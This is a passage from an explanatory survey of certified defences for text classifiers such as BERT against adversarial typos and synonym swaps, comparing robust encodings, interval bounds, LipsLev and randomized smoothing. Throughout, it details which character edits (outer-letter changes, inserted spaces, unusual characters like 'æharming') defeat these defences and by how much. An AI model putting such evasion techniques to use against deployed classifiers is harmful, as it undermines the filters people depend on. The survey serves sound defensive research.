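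In *GLUE Human Baseline*, crowdworkers agreed with the official labels on only 80.8% of the MRPC pairs and 80.4% of the QQP pairs. BERT scores higher on both tasks, and so does the agglomerative classifier, at 83.8% and 85.0%. BERT may therefore have learned patterns in how these datasets were made, and some of those patterns could survive a coarse encoding. On MNLI, however, the crowdworkers scored about 92%, more than 20 points above the agglomerative classifier.

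An experiment could distinguish these explanations by testing the two changes separately, replacing the unknown strings in one run and merging vocabulary words in another. Jones and colleagues report results only for the complete encodings.

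## Does the guarantee hold up when the attacker makes other edits?

All the robust accuracies above assume an attacker who makes at most one edit per word, uses only lowercase letters, keeps each word's first and last letters, and leaves the spaces alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the defense with and without these rules. They trained BERT for SST-2 on the agglomerative clusters and attacked it with Charmer, their greedy search for harmful character edits. Charmer changed the answer on 0.96% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly when it was limited to edits within the rules, and on 100% when it was not.

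### Lifting one rule at a time

Charmer attacked 872 reviews and could insert, delete or replace up to ten characters in each, choosing from the 55 characters that occur in the dataset. The encoded classifier labelled 732 of the reviews (83.94%) correctly before the attack, and the success rates are shares of those 732. For comparison, the same attack was run on BERT behind the typo-corrector by Pruthi and colleagues, which had 88.53% accuracy on unedited text.

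Abad Rocamora and colleagues then removed each rule separately while keeping the others. In the table, "still correct" is the share of all 872 reviews that the classifier labels correctly after the attack, calculated from the published rates.

| Rule lifted | Encoding, attack success | Encoding, still correct | Typo-corrector, attack success | Typo-corrector, still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
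| None | 0.96% | 83.1% | 70.34% | 26.3% |
| No edits to words under four characters | 0.96% | 83.1% | 74.61% | 22.5% |
| One edit per word | 5.46% | 79.4% | 74.09% | 22.9% |
| Last letter unchanged | 71.72% | 23.7% | 93.91% | 5.4% |
| First letter unchanged | 88.93% | 9.3% | 98.58% | 1.3% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 98.09% | 1.6% | 99.22% | 0.7% |
| All five | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The encoding does better than the typo-corrector in every row except the last, where both fail completely. But once the attacker can change a last letter, a first letter or the alphabet, the encoded classifier scores far below the roughly 50% it would get by always predicting the same label.

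Pruthi and colleagues don't let the attacker edit short words, and lifting that rule makes their system slightly weaker. Jones and colleagues never had the rule, so lifting it makes no difference to their encoding. Their clusters already account for an attacker who turns "was" into "wis".

The 0.96% corresponds to only seven reviews. In the 2020 experiment, on a different set of SST-2 reviews, the complete check found harmful typos for about 2.9% of the correctly labelled ones. Charmer's lower figure is unsurprising, because the rules let it edit at most ten words, none short, and prevented it from swapping two letters, which takes two single-character edits to the same word. Its greedy search can also miss harmful typos. The result is consistent with the certificates, but the complete check is stronger evidence of how the encoding performs under its own assumptions.

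When no rules restricted it, Charmer also defeated unprotected BERT on every review that BERT had labelled correctly. It needed 1.47 edits on average against unprotected BERT and 1.28 against BERT with the typo-corrector, so correcting the text first gave no protection against this attacker.

### How one edit can erase a word

The failures occur because the encoding replaces any string outside the vocabulary that isn't a permitted typo of a known word with the placeholder for a hidden word. Suppose an attacker replaces the "a" in "charming" with "ö". The permitted edits add only the letters a to z, so "chörming" is not in the typo set of "charming" or of any other likely vocabulary word. BERT receives the placeholder and has to guess the word from its context, while a person can still recognize "charming".

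Two ordinary edits can have the same effect. "Chaxxrming" is two insertions away from "charming" and also becomes the placeholder. Yet allowing repeated edits to a word raised Charmer's success rate surprisingly little, to 5.46%, probably because a greedy search picks each edit for its immediate effect. The first extra "x" leaves the token unchanged, so nothing indicates that a second one would help. A search that tried pairs of edits might succeed much more often, so the 5.46% probably makes the encoding look more robust than it is.

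Outer letters are a weak point for a different reason. Words with different outer letters never share a token, so replacing the first letter of a known word always changes its token, as when "dull" becomes "full". Deleting the first letter can also change the token, as when "charming" becomes "harming". The encoding removes much of the information in the inner letters, so the classifier depends more on the outer ones.

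Inserting a space also changes the number of words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show a review that calls several parts of a film "astounding". Replacing the "u" with a space gives "asto nding", which the encoding turns into "also nothing". In another review, "desperate" becomes "desp rate" and then "deep role". The encoding turns "rate" into "role" even without a typo, since the two four-letter words have the same first and last letters and share a token. The typo-corrector makes similar mistakes, such as turning "ch rming" into "cold running".

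The rule about lowercase English letters excludes spaces, punctuation and accented letters. The 98.09% success rate doesn't show how much each of them contributes, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that both defences have particular trouble with spaces inside words. The breakdown matters because some of these edits are much easier to defend against than others.

### The certificate's scope

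The certificates remain valid because they cover only permitted typos, and "asto nding" is not one. A certified review can still be easy to attack with an edit outside the typo set.

The consequences are different for a deployed system, which can only certify the text it receives. Suppose it receives "chörming". The permitted edits include replacing any inner character with a letter, so the typo set of "chörming" contains "charming", even though "chörming" is not in the typo set of "charming". The system therefore also checks the encoding of the original sentence. If the "ö" changed the label, the system finds two different labels and abstains.

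The guarantee doesn't protect against "æharming", an attacked word from the published examples. Every permitted edit keeps the "æ" at the start, and hardly any English word begins with it, so all the variants become the placeholder for unknown words. If the other words are stable, the system certifies a label that the attacker has already changed. The certificate is correct for the received text but doesn't cover the original. Refusing to certify text with unusual characters would catch "æharming" but not "harming", which is an ordinary word.

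### A false sense of robustness?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that the encoding and the typo-corrector both give a false sense of robustness. They consider the rules unrealistic, and point out that earlier attacks already insert and delete spaces. They also object to the reason for keeping the outer letters unchanged, which is to keep every word readable. An attacker on a sentence classifier, they argue, can make one word unreadable as long as the sentence keeps its meaning.

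The case for the rules rests on the psycholinguistic finding about jumbled inner letters. This finding is a good reason to require that a classifier withstand inner edits, but a weaker reason to exclude all other edits from the typo set, because it doesn't show that they all confuse readers. Most people would read "æharming" correctly in a film review, for example.

Still, Jones and colleagues give exact rules for the typo set, with examples on both sides of its boundary, so anyone can check whether a given edit is covered. Because the rules are explicit, it was also possible to lift them one by one. The charge of false assurance is fair against anyone who takes "robust accuracy" to mean robustness to misspellings in general, or who deploys the system on that basis, but it is less fair as a description of the original claim.

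Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider *adversarial training* more promising. In this approach, a search looks for harmful edits while the classifier is learning, and the classifier trains on what the search finds. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as still a standard way to make language models more robust. Using Charmer for the search, they trained BERT on SST-2 five times and then allowed the attacker one edit anywhere in a review, without the other rules:

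| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, one edit | Still correct, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 33% |
| On Charmer's character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 69% |
| On word substitutions | 80.94% | 67.34% | 26% |

Training on character edits more than doubled accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy was about three points higher than the encoding's. This is good evidence for using it against an attacker who makes a single edit of any kind. The two methods' accuracies under attack can't be compared directly, because the experiments allowed up to ten edits against the encoded classifier and only one against the adversarially trained classifier.

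Training and testing used the same attack, Charmer, so a different search might find errors that it missed. Checking every possible version of a review would be feasible for one edit. An average SST-2 review has about 214 positions where a character could be inserted, deleted or replaced, and 56 options at each (the 55 characters or none), which gives fewer than 12,000 versions. Two edits give tens of millions.

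Adversarial training also has a limited scope. Training BERT on word substitutions did not protect it from character edits, and training it on character edits left it just as vulnerable to word substitutions, which still succeeded about 95% of the time. The scope of adversarial training is harder to state than that of the guarantee, because it depends on what the classifier learned from its training examples.

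Earlier results from Pruthi and colleagues were less encouraging. Adversarially trained BERT was 69.2% accurate against one harmful swap, 63.6% against one deletion and 50.0% against one insertion. With their typo-corrector, accuracy was 88.3%, 81.1% and 78.0%. Their attacker kept the outer letters fixed, which favours a defence designed for that case. The two sets of experiments also used different training methods, and it is hard to say how much of the later improvement comes from a better search.

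Protecting against more kinds of edits can reduce accuracy in adversarial training too. In a follow-up study, *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that places images and captions in a common space. On a news classification task, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. But when the training attack could make any edit, accuracy at recognizing images fell from 74.7% for the original model to 65.5%. The researchers therefore prohibited edits that create new English words, which preserved most of the accuracy on images.

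This rule and the 2020 one exclude different edits. Jones and colleagues let their attacker change "was" to "ways" but not "dull" to "dulö", while the later rule allows the second change but not the first. Training without the later rule did harm because one edit can turn the name of one object into that of another, and a network trained to ignore that edit learns to confuse the two objects. Clusters that merge different words cause a similar problem.

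### Removing unusual characters

The simplest way to repair the encoding is to delete every character except a to z from a word before looking up its token. Neither team reports testing this, but its effect on the guarantee is easy to work out.

If an attacker inserts any number of unusual characters anywhere in a word made up of letters, deleting them restores the original word. If the attacker replaces an inner letter with an unusual character, deleting that character leaves the original word with one letter missing, which is already in the word's typo set. For example, "chörming" becomes "chrming" and gets the token of "charming". The existing certificate therefore covers these edits without new clusters or extra runs of the classifier.

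The step has to skip standalone numbers and punctuation marks, which it would otherwise delete entirely. Converting accented letters to plain ones first also makes sense, so that "café" becomes "cafe" rather than "caf". Words with one apostrophe cause little trouble. Deleting the apostrophe turns "we'll" into "well", but the connected component encoding already gives these two words the same token, because deleting an inner character is a permitted edit.

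Removing unusual characters closes the gap only if the attacker leaves a word's first and last letters unchanged. If the attacker changes "charming" to "æharming", deleting the "æ" leaves "harming", which may be worse than a placeholder.

### Spaces inside words

An encoding that processes words one at a time can't be stable against inserted spaces. It produces one token per word, so a space that splits a word in two always makes the encoding longer, even if every string gets the same token.

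The program can still certify a sentence against such splits by adding the pair of tokens from each split to the word's possible encodings. A word of n letters has n − 1 places for a new space and n − 2 inner letters that a space could replace, which makes 2n − 3 splits, or 13 for "charming".

The list quickly becomes too long, though. Ten eight-letter words with one ordinary token each would have up to 14¹⁰, or about 289 billion, encodings, and the limit is 10,000. If the attacker may split only one word in the sentence, there are at most 131 encodings. Even with a list that short, the classifier can be wrong about some entries, and one that has never been trained on split words may well be wrong about "also nothing".

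Another option is to rejoin the pieces before encoding the text, but a program would have to decide which neighbouring strings belong together. In one published example, the attack turns the name "nolan" into "no an". Both pieces are ordinary words, so only the context shows that they belong together. Like the typo-corrector, a program that uses context makes a complete check much harder.

### Freeing the outer letters

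Allowing edits to the outer letters adds exactly 104 strings to the typo set of any word whose neighbouring letters all differ, whatever its length. These are 50 substitutions, 50 insertions, two deletions and two swaps. "Miserable", for example, would have 494 variants instead of 390.

The clusters would change much more, because many more words would share typos. Every pair of two-letter words would share one. For example, "ab" and "cd" can both become "ad". To give every word a single reachable token, the encoding would have to merge all two-letter words, including "is", "no" and "we".

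Longer words would then join the same cluster. A three-letter word abc and a two-letter word az with the same first letter can both become abz, by replacing c with z in abc or inserting b into az, so they would share a token. A vocabulary of 100,000 words almost certainly has a two-letter entry for each first letter, even if it is only an abbreviation, so all words of two or three letters, including "the", "not", "bad" and "fun", would share one token.

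The same argument extends to longer words. A word joins the cluster of any word one letter shorter if the two are identical after removing the last two letters of the longer word and the last letter of the shorter one. "Love" joins "lot" because both can become "lote", and "hate" joins "hat". "Good" is one deletion away from "god", which shares the typo "gad" with "bad". A sentiment classifier would therefore receive the same token for "good", "bad", "love" and "hate". If edits can't change a word's first and last letters, "good" and "bad" always have different tokens.

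Long words would be affected less because fewer words are close to them, but the merging would not be limited to short words. In Siew's graph of English words, 28% of the words belong to one connected component. If the attacker could also edit the first and last letters, a robust encoding would need all the links in her graph and more, so its largest component on the same word list would be at least as big.

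Letting the attacker change the last letter but not the first would be a poor compromise. Any two three-letter words with the same first letter would share a typo, since "bad" and "bug" can both become "bag". The words of two and three letters would have at most 26 tokens, one for each first letter, compared with up to 676 when both outer letters are fixed. The agglomerative method could give some of these words separate tokens, but only by leaving others with several tokens for an attacker to choose from.

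A defender could also keep the 2020 clusters and change only the check, so that it covers more typos. The proof that the program lists every possible encoding holds for any set of typos, as long as the attacker edits each word independently, so the program would look up 494 variants of "miserable" instead of 390. The certificates would then cover edits to the outer letters, but few reviews would receive one. In Charmer's results, lifting the restriction on the first letter alone lowered robust accuracy on those 872 reviews to 9.3%, so it could be no higher if the attacker could edit both outer letters.

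That figure applies to an attacker who can edit up to ten words. If the attacker could edit only one word per review, the lists would be short and more reviews might keep their label. The same enumeration would give the exact robust accuracy for this attacker, but neither team reports it. Certificates based on edit distance also limit the total number of edits to a text, rather than where in a word they may occur.

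## How does this guarantee compare with other certificates against character edits?

Three other methods can certify text classifiers against edits. *Interval bound propagation* tracks ranges of values through the network, a *Lipschitz bound* limits how much a single edit can change the output, and *randomized smoothing* takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the text. All three can cover edits that robust encodings leave out, such as changes to the first letter of a word. But they can fail to certify a text that is safe, and of the three, only randomized smoothing has results for a pre-trained model like BERT.

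### Ranges of values

Huang and colleagues certify small networks that receive each character as a vector. They replace one character at a time, compute the first layer's outputs for every permitted replacement, and record the lowest and highest value of each output. Each later layer turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs, and the last layer gives a range for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted replacement can change the prediction.

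The ranges are usually wider than necessary. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b, and two versions of a sentence give a = 1, b = 0 and a = 2, b = 3. The unit's outputs are then 2 and 1. But the ranges, 1 to 2 for a and 0 to 3 for b, allow any output from −1 to 4. The lower limit comes from a = 1 and b = 3, a combination that neither version produces. This excess width tends to build up from layer to layer, which is why the method suits shallow networks.

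Handling several replacements takes one more step. Suppose three replacements at different positions change the input by d₁, d₂ and d₃. Their combined change, d₁ + d₂ + d₃, is the average of 3d₁, 3d₂ and 3d₃. An average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged, so the program can examine single replacements with three times their usual effect. This argument doesn't work for insertions, because an added letter moves all the later ones along by one place.

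With ordinary training, the ranges were too wide to certify many texts, so Huang and colleagues included the worst-case scores in the training objective. They tested the resulting network on SST, the film-review collection from which SST-2 comes, allowing up to three replacements of a character with one from a neighbouring key. It was 74.2% accurate on clean text and 73.1% accurate under every permitted combination, which they confirmed by trying them all. An ordinarily trained network scored 79.8% and 10.3%. The ranges certified about as many reviews as the exhaustive check did, but need only two passes through the network, plus a first-layer computation for each single replacement. On AG News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, the specially trained network scored 87.6% on clean text and 87.1% under any two replacements.

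Jones and colleagues compare their robust accuracy of 80.7% on SST-2 with 74.9% for this method, but the 74.9% comes from an incomplete search against the network trained on harmful typos. The correct figure is 73.1%, which widens the encoding's lead. However, the encoding was also paired with a stronger model. Undefended BERT scored 93.8%, so making it robust lowered accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the convolutional network.

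Jones and colleagues call Huang and colleagues' 2019 typo set smaller than their own 2020 set. The 2019 set contains far fewer strings, but some of them are outside the 2020 set. For example, Huang and colleagues change "choose your reaction" to "choose tour reaction", which the 2020 set excludes because the first letter of a word changes.

### A limit on the effect of each edit

The *Levenshtein distance* between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, which certifies a prediction for all texts up to a given distance. LipsLev calculates a Lipschitz constant G, the most that one edit anywhere in the text can change the network's margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the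 score of another class. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.7, so the prediction stays the same. The certified radius is the margin divided by G and rounded down, using the other class that gives the smallest result.

The method computes G by multiplying together one constant for each layer. The layers inside the network produce sequences of vectors rather than letters, so this requires a distance that applies to both. The chosen distance aligns two sequences and adds up the sizes of the differences between matched vectors and the sizes of any unmatched vectors. It equals the Levenshtein distance when each letter is written as a vector containing a single 1 and a suitable measure of size is used. Because the distance allows unmatched vectors, the method can cover insertions and deletions. During training, the method divides each layer's output by its constant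 so that G is never more than 1.

This constraint reduced a network's accuracy from 89.0% to 62.8% in a test on SST-2 reviews held out from training. Without it, a network of the same design had a G of about 2,850, and none of its predictions could be certified.

In the main experiments, which all used a single convolutional layer, the most accurate AG News network scored 74.8% on clean text. LipsLev certified correct predictions for 38.8% of texts at distance 1 and 13.9% at distance 2. On SST-2, the network with the most certificates scored 69.7% on clean text, with certified accuracy of 18.7% at distance 1 and 1.8% at distance 2. A classifier that always gave the same label would have a certified accuracy of about 50%, so these certificates are of little use yet. Certified accuracy was much higher on a set of fake and genuine news articles, at 91.3% for distance 1 and 75.3% for distance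 2, but that test used only 50 articles.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran every distance-1 variant through the network, up to 33,742 for an SST-2 review. The label stayed correct across all variants for 45.2% of the SST-2 reviews, and LipsLev failed to certify more than half of these. LipsLev is faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per review compared with 2.3 seconds for checking every variant. The paper says it is four to seven orders of magnitude faster, but the reported times correspond to speedups of about 900 to 140,000 times.

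For short texts and a single edit, the complete check is still a practical alternative to LipsLev, and it needs no special training.

Neither interval bounds nor LipsLev yet certifies BERT against character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that other researchers have computed interval bounds for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but only against synonym substitutions. Lipschitz bounds are also hard to apply to BERT because one edit can change how the tokenizer splits a word and because standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. A robust encoding avoids both problems because the enumeration needs only the classifier's predictions.

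### A vote over shortened copies

Randomized smoothing also needs only the classifier's outputs. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each token of an input with probability p, classifies what remains, and repeats the process thousands of times. The most common label becomes the prediction. The tokens can be bytes, letters or words.

It may seem odd that random deletions also protect against insertions and substitutions. Suppose that an attacker substitutes r tokens. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all of them, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore lower a label's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If there are two classes and the winning label has a share μ, it keeps its majority as long as

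μ − (1 − pʳ) > 1/2.

Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Even if the vote is unanimous, with μ = 1, the condition requires pʳ > 1/2. The deletion rate therefore caps the radius at 3 edits for a rate of 80%, 6 for 90% and 13 for 95%. Certifying two edits requires deleting more than 71% of the tokens.

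A classifier can stay accurate on long inputs even when most of the input is deleted. RS-Del detects malicious software from the bytes of a program file. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, its accuracy on one dataset was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. It was correct with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes for 91% of the files.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extend the method to more than two classes and apply it to text in *CERT-ED*. They fine-tune RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pre-training, on texts with random words missing. They delete whole words and count the attacker's edits in words. On emails averaging 228 words, deleting 90% of the words lowered spam-detection accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. The median radius was 6 words, the highest possible at this rate. IMDB film reviews have a similar average length, but accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%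 and the median radius was only 2 words. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, which random deletion usually removes.

When a certificate's radius is measured in words, replacing a word counts as one edit no matter how many letters change. A radius of 6 therefore covers any misspellings of up to six words, including changes to their first and last letters. Inserting a space into a word counts as two edits, because it replaces the word with one piece and adds another. But the same radius also covers replacing "likes" with "hates", an example the RS-Del paper uses to show that a certificate can force a wrong label. A robust encoding has the same problem with "immoral" and "immortal", but far less often.

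The CERT-ED paper mentions deleting characters instead of words, so that the guarantee would not have to cover whole-word replacements, but gives no results for this option. It would probably work badly on SST-2, because an average review has a little over 100 characters and certifying two edits would leave the classifier with about 30 scattered characters.

Smoothing also helps against attacks that exceed the certified radius. DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters within words, lowered the accuracy of unprotected RoBERTa to 80.2% on the emails and 30.0% on IMDB. With smoothing, accuracy under attack was 94.3% on the emails and 49.9% on IMDB, though the IMDB result is no better than always giving the same label. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Huang and colleagues stopped each search after ten minutes.

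A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a sample of the possible deletions. CERT-ED uses 5,000 copies of each text, 4,000 of them to estimate the radius, and states its certificates with 95% confidence. Greater confidence need not reduce the radius much. If all 4,000 copies get the same label, the standard binomial bound puts that label's true share above 99.9% with 95% confidence, and above 99.6% with 99.9999% confidence. Both bounds give a radius of 6 words at a deletion rate of 90%.

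### Results under different rules

The CERT-ED paper plots certified accuracy but does not list the values, so the table below gives a lower limit calculated from the median radius. At least half of the texts have a radius no smaller than the median, and in the worst case all the misclassified texts are among them. For IMDB, where 11.7% of texts are misclassified, the lower limit is 50% − 11.7%, or about 38%.

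| Method | Dataset | Model | Permitted edits | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative encoding | SST-2 | BERT | one inner edit in every word | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Interval bounds | SST | shallow convolutional network | 3 replacements by a neighbouring key | 74.2% | 73.1%, by complete check |
| Interval bounds | AG News | shallow convolutional network | 2 replacements by a neighbouring key | 87.6% | 87.1%, by complete check |
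| LipsLev | SST-2 | one-layer convolutional network | 1 character edit anywhere | 69.7% | 18.7% |
| LipsLev | SST-2 | one-layer convolutional network | 2 character edits anywhere | 69.7% | 1.8% |
| LipsLev | AG News | one-layer convolutional network | 1 character edit anywhere | 74.8% | 38.8% |
| LipsLev | AG News | one-layer convolutional network | 2 character edits anywhere | 74.8% | 13.9% |
| CERT-ED | AG News | RoBERTa | 2 word edits | 93.3% | at least 43% |
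| CERT-ED | IMDB | RoBERTa | 2 word edits | 88.3% | at least 38% |
| CERT-ED | spam emails | RoBERTa | 6 word edits | 97.8% | at least 47% |
| RS-Del | program files | MalConv, a convolutional network | 128 byte edits | 96.5% | 91% |

The rows cannot be ranked, even where the dataset is the same, because the permitted edits differ. The encoding's certificate allows one edit in every word, which can add up to a large Levenshtein distance, but no edits to spaces or to a word's first or last letter. A Levenshtein certificate of radius one or two allows edits anywhere, but at most one or two in the whole text. For "the movie was miserable", the encoding's certificate covers "thae mvie wis misreable", at a Levenshtein distance of five, but not "he movie was miserable", which is one deletion away. A Levenshtein certificate of radius 2 covers only the second text.

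The encoding's test is also exact, except for the rare sentences with too many encodings to check, whereas the other methods may fail to certify a safe text. Its certificates are deterministic rather than probabilistic, like those from interval bounds and LipsLev.

The computation needed to certify a text varies just as widely. LipsLev needs one pass through a tiny network. The encoding needs at most eight passes through BERT for most SST-2 reviews. CERT-ED needs 5,000 passes through RoBERTa, which took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds per text on a data-centre graphics processor.

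The encoding is the only one of these methods that gives useful results on short texts when an attacker puts small typos into many words, but CERT-ED is a better fit for an attacker who can change a few words of a long email in any way.

A defender could also combine the two methods, although neither team reports trying this. The system would encode the text first and then apply CERT-ED's random deletions to the encoded tokens. A one-edit typo in a word with a single reachable token doesn't change the encoded text, so it wouldn't count against the radius. Any other change to a word, such as "æharming" for "charming", would count as one edit. An email with a radius of 6 would then keep its label even if an attacker put one such typo into every word with a single reachable token and completely rewrote six other words. The combined system would lose accuracy from both the merged words and the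 deleted ones.

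## Can variants be merged with less loss of information?

Most readers would take "I lome this film" to mean "I love this film", and "the jokes are lome" to mean "the jokes are lame". A robust encoding can't make this distinction, because it looks up each word separately and gives "lome" the same token in both sentences. Jones and colleagues consider encodings that use context promising, but they did not build one or settle how to keep it stable.

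### What a perfect corrector would keep

An ideal corrector, or oracle, would always restore the word the writer meant. Every misspelling of a sentence would then be encoded as the original sentence, and no two words would share a token. Stability and fidelity would both be maximal, and the classifier would lose no accuracy on clean text.

No program can recover the intended word in every sentence, however well it uses context. "A love story" and "a lame story" can both become "a lome story", and nothing in the misspelled text shows which one the writer meant. Any encoding must therefore either merge the two sentences or let a typo change the encoding of at least one. Context helps only when it rules out one of the readings, as in "I lome this film".

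The argument about connected components also applies to sentences. The vertices of the graph are now all the sentences that people might write, and an edge joins any two that share a misspelling. For every sentence to have only one reachable encoding, all the sentences in a component must have the same one. Context reduces the merging because implausible sentences such as "I lame this film" are not vertices, so they can't link other sentences. If every sequence of vocabulary words counted as a sentence, the result would be the connected component encoding again. The graph only shows what context could achieve in principle, because nobody could list all plausible sentences.

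Real correctors make mistakes, and a typo in one word can change the corrector's output for another, so the program must again search over all perturbations. The search would be smaller if the corrector used only a word and its immediate neighbours. For "the movie was miserable", the program would have to try 6,688,344 local combinations of typos instead of 431,842,320 whole sentences, and the number of local combinations would grow roughly in proportion to the sentence's length. The program could then run the classifier on every combination of the outputs it found. Some of those combinations might not be reachable, so a few safe sentences would fail to get a certificate. Even so, 6.7 million runs of a corrector are far more work than the 728 lookups that a robust encoding needs.

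### When a merge costs no accuracy

*Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, the work on program authorship by Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, includes a general theory of what merging loses. It considers the same kind of attacker, against whom all inputs in a connected component need the same label.

The best choice is the component's most common label. The highest robust accuracy that normalization allows is therefore the share of inputs that have their component's most common label. If the inputs in a component all have the same most likely label, merging them does not reduce accuracy. If their most likely labels differ, merging lowers accuracy on clean text, but it need not lower robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that when every change can be undone by further changes, normalization and ideal adversarial training have the same best robust accuracy.

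Normalization can do worse when changes are one-way. In an example from the same paper, an input that makes up 2% of the data can turn into either of two others, which make up 49% each and can't be changed back. All three have different labels. A classifier that gives all three the same label, as normalization requires, is right at most 49% of the time. One that labels only the two common inputs correctly has a robust accuracy of 98%.

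Typos can cause the same loss, even though each edit is reversible, because the attacker can make only one edit per word. Suppose that each text is a single word, that "at" and "about" each make up 49% of texts and "abet" makes up 2%, and that all three have different labels. The connected component encoding gives them one token, so robust accuracy is at most 49%. If "at" has its own token and "abet" shares one with "about", robust accuracy can reach 98%, since no single edit turns "at" into a string with the other token. The theorem on reversible changes therefore doesn't show that the connected component encoding loses no robust accuracy.

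Wang and colleagues also suggest combining the two defences by normalizing the reversible changes and using adversarial training for the rest. For typos, a system could apply the exact code for reordered letters and then train on harmful insertions, deletions and substitutions. This would keep most words distinct and guarantee that reordering inner letters has no effect, but the system's resistance to other typos would be unproven.

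In the authorship experiments, the normalizer covers 35 of the attacker's 42 options for rewriting code. It doesn't cover renaming variables and functions, partly because names can be important evidence of who wrote a program. The normalizer raised accuracy on attacked programs by about 70% over undefended models and by about 45% over adversarial training. Preparing the models took less than 12 hours, while adversarial training took more than 20 days. But the practical normalizer only approximates the exact normal form, because finding a whole component can take too long, so the proof doesn't fully apply to it.

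### One code for words with similar meanings

Merging loses less information when the merged words mean the same thing. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defends classifiers against an attacker who replaces words with synonyms. It measures similarity of meaning by the distance between word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms further apart.

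The algorithm goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest and skips any word that already has a code. For each remaining word:

1. It finds up to ten nearest words within a distance of 0.5.
2. If any of these already has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest one that does. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
3. All the neighbours that still have no code get the same one.

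The clusters depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the words. Suppose four words form a chain in which only adjacent words are close enough to count as synonyms. If the algorithm starts with the first word, the second gets its code. If it then visits the fourth, the third gets the fourth word's code. The second and third words are synonyms but have different codes, so an attacker can still change the code by swapping one for the other. If the algorithm had visited the third word before the fourth, all four would share a code. Visiting words in order of frequency makes such splits less harmful. In the experiments on film reviews, accuracy under attack was much lower when the order was random.

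The results for BERT show the lowest accuracy under any of three searches for harmful synonyms:

| Dataset | BERT, clean | BERT, attack | Synonym Encoding, clean | Synonym Encoding, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 92.3% | 24.5% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| AG News | 94.6% | 58.5% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7% | 15.7% | 76.2% | 66.4% |

The encoding lowers accuracy on clean text by 0.5 to 2.8 points, compared with 10.7 points for the agglomerative typo encoding on SST-2. Part of the difference is probably that the words it merges have similar meanings, but the texts matter too. When Wang and colleagues replaced a random tenth of the words in AG News with arbitrary other words, a convolutional network lost only 2.4% of its accuracy. The articles evidently contain enough clues to their topic that a classifier can usually do without some of them. But SST-2 reviews are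 short, and one wrong adjective can decide the label.

On IMDB, a convolutional network was more accurate on clean text with Synonym Encoding than with certified training by interval bounds (86.8% versus 78.6%), but less accurate under the worst attack (66.4% versus 71.5%). The attacks on Synonym Encoding used only 200 texts per dataset, and the accuracies under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

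A certificate would be easy to add to Synonym Encoding. The method looks up each word separately, so the enumeration used for typos also works for synonyms. If the attacker may replace a word only with one of its ten nearest synonyms, finding the reachable codes takes at most 11 lookups per word. The paper reports no such check, so the exact robust accuracy is unknown.

Protecting against both typos and synonyms would require more merging than protecting against either alone. Suppose "adore" and "love" are synonyms, and so are "lame" and "pathetic". "Love" and "lame" share the typo "lome", so all four words would be in one component, and "adore" would have the same token as "pathetic".

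### Clusters of altered sentences

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to large language models, so its prediction is a vote over altered copies of a text. It clusters whole copies rather than words, and forms new clusters for every input.

A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of them. It makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text, replacing randomly chosen words in each copy with synonyms. Another network turns each copy into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups copies with similar vectors. Only the copies in the largest cluster vote, because the system assumes that copies whose meaning has changed are scattered among the smaller clusters. The certificate gives, with 95% confidence, the number of words in the shortened text that an attacker could substitute without changing the result.

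With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, clustering raised the average certified radius slightly, from 1.51 to 1.58 words on SST-2, from 3.38 to 3.51 on AG News, and from 1.05 to 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. An older method that masks words without filling them in had radii of 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on these datasets, so most of CluCERT's advantage over it comes from the synonyms.

The certificates are also weaker than the term suggests. The formula for the radius contains a factor for how often an attack changes the vote of a copy it affects. The authors define this factor as a worst case over all permitted attacks, but in practice they estimate it from the original text, assuming independence. Certificates that use the estimate are therefore not strictly proven.

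Clustering the copies also causes a problem for the proof. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 copies vote "positive", and the largest cluster has 500 copies, of which 450 vote "positive". Counting only that cluster raises the positive share from 60% to 90%, which gives a larger radius. But the proof only limits how far an attack can move the share among all copies. An attack might also change which copies are in the largest cluster, and the proof doesn't cover that. The shortening step has the same weakness, since changing a word in the full text might change which words the language model keeps. A fixed clustering of words avoids both problems because the attacker can't alter the clusters.

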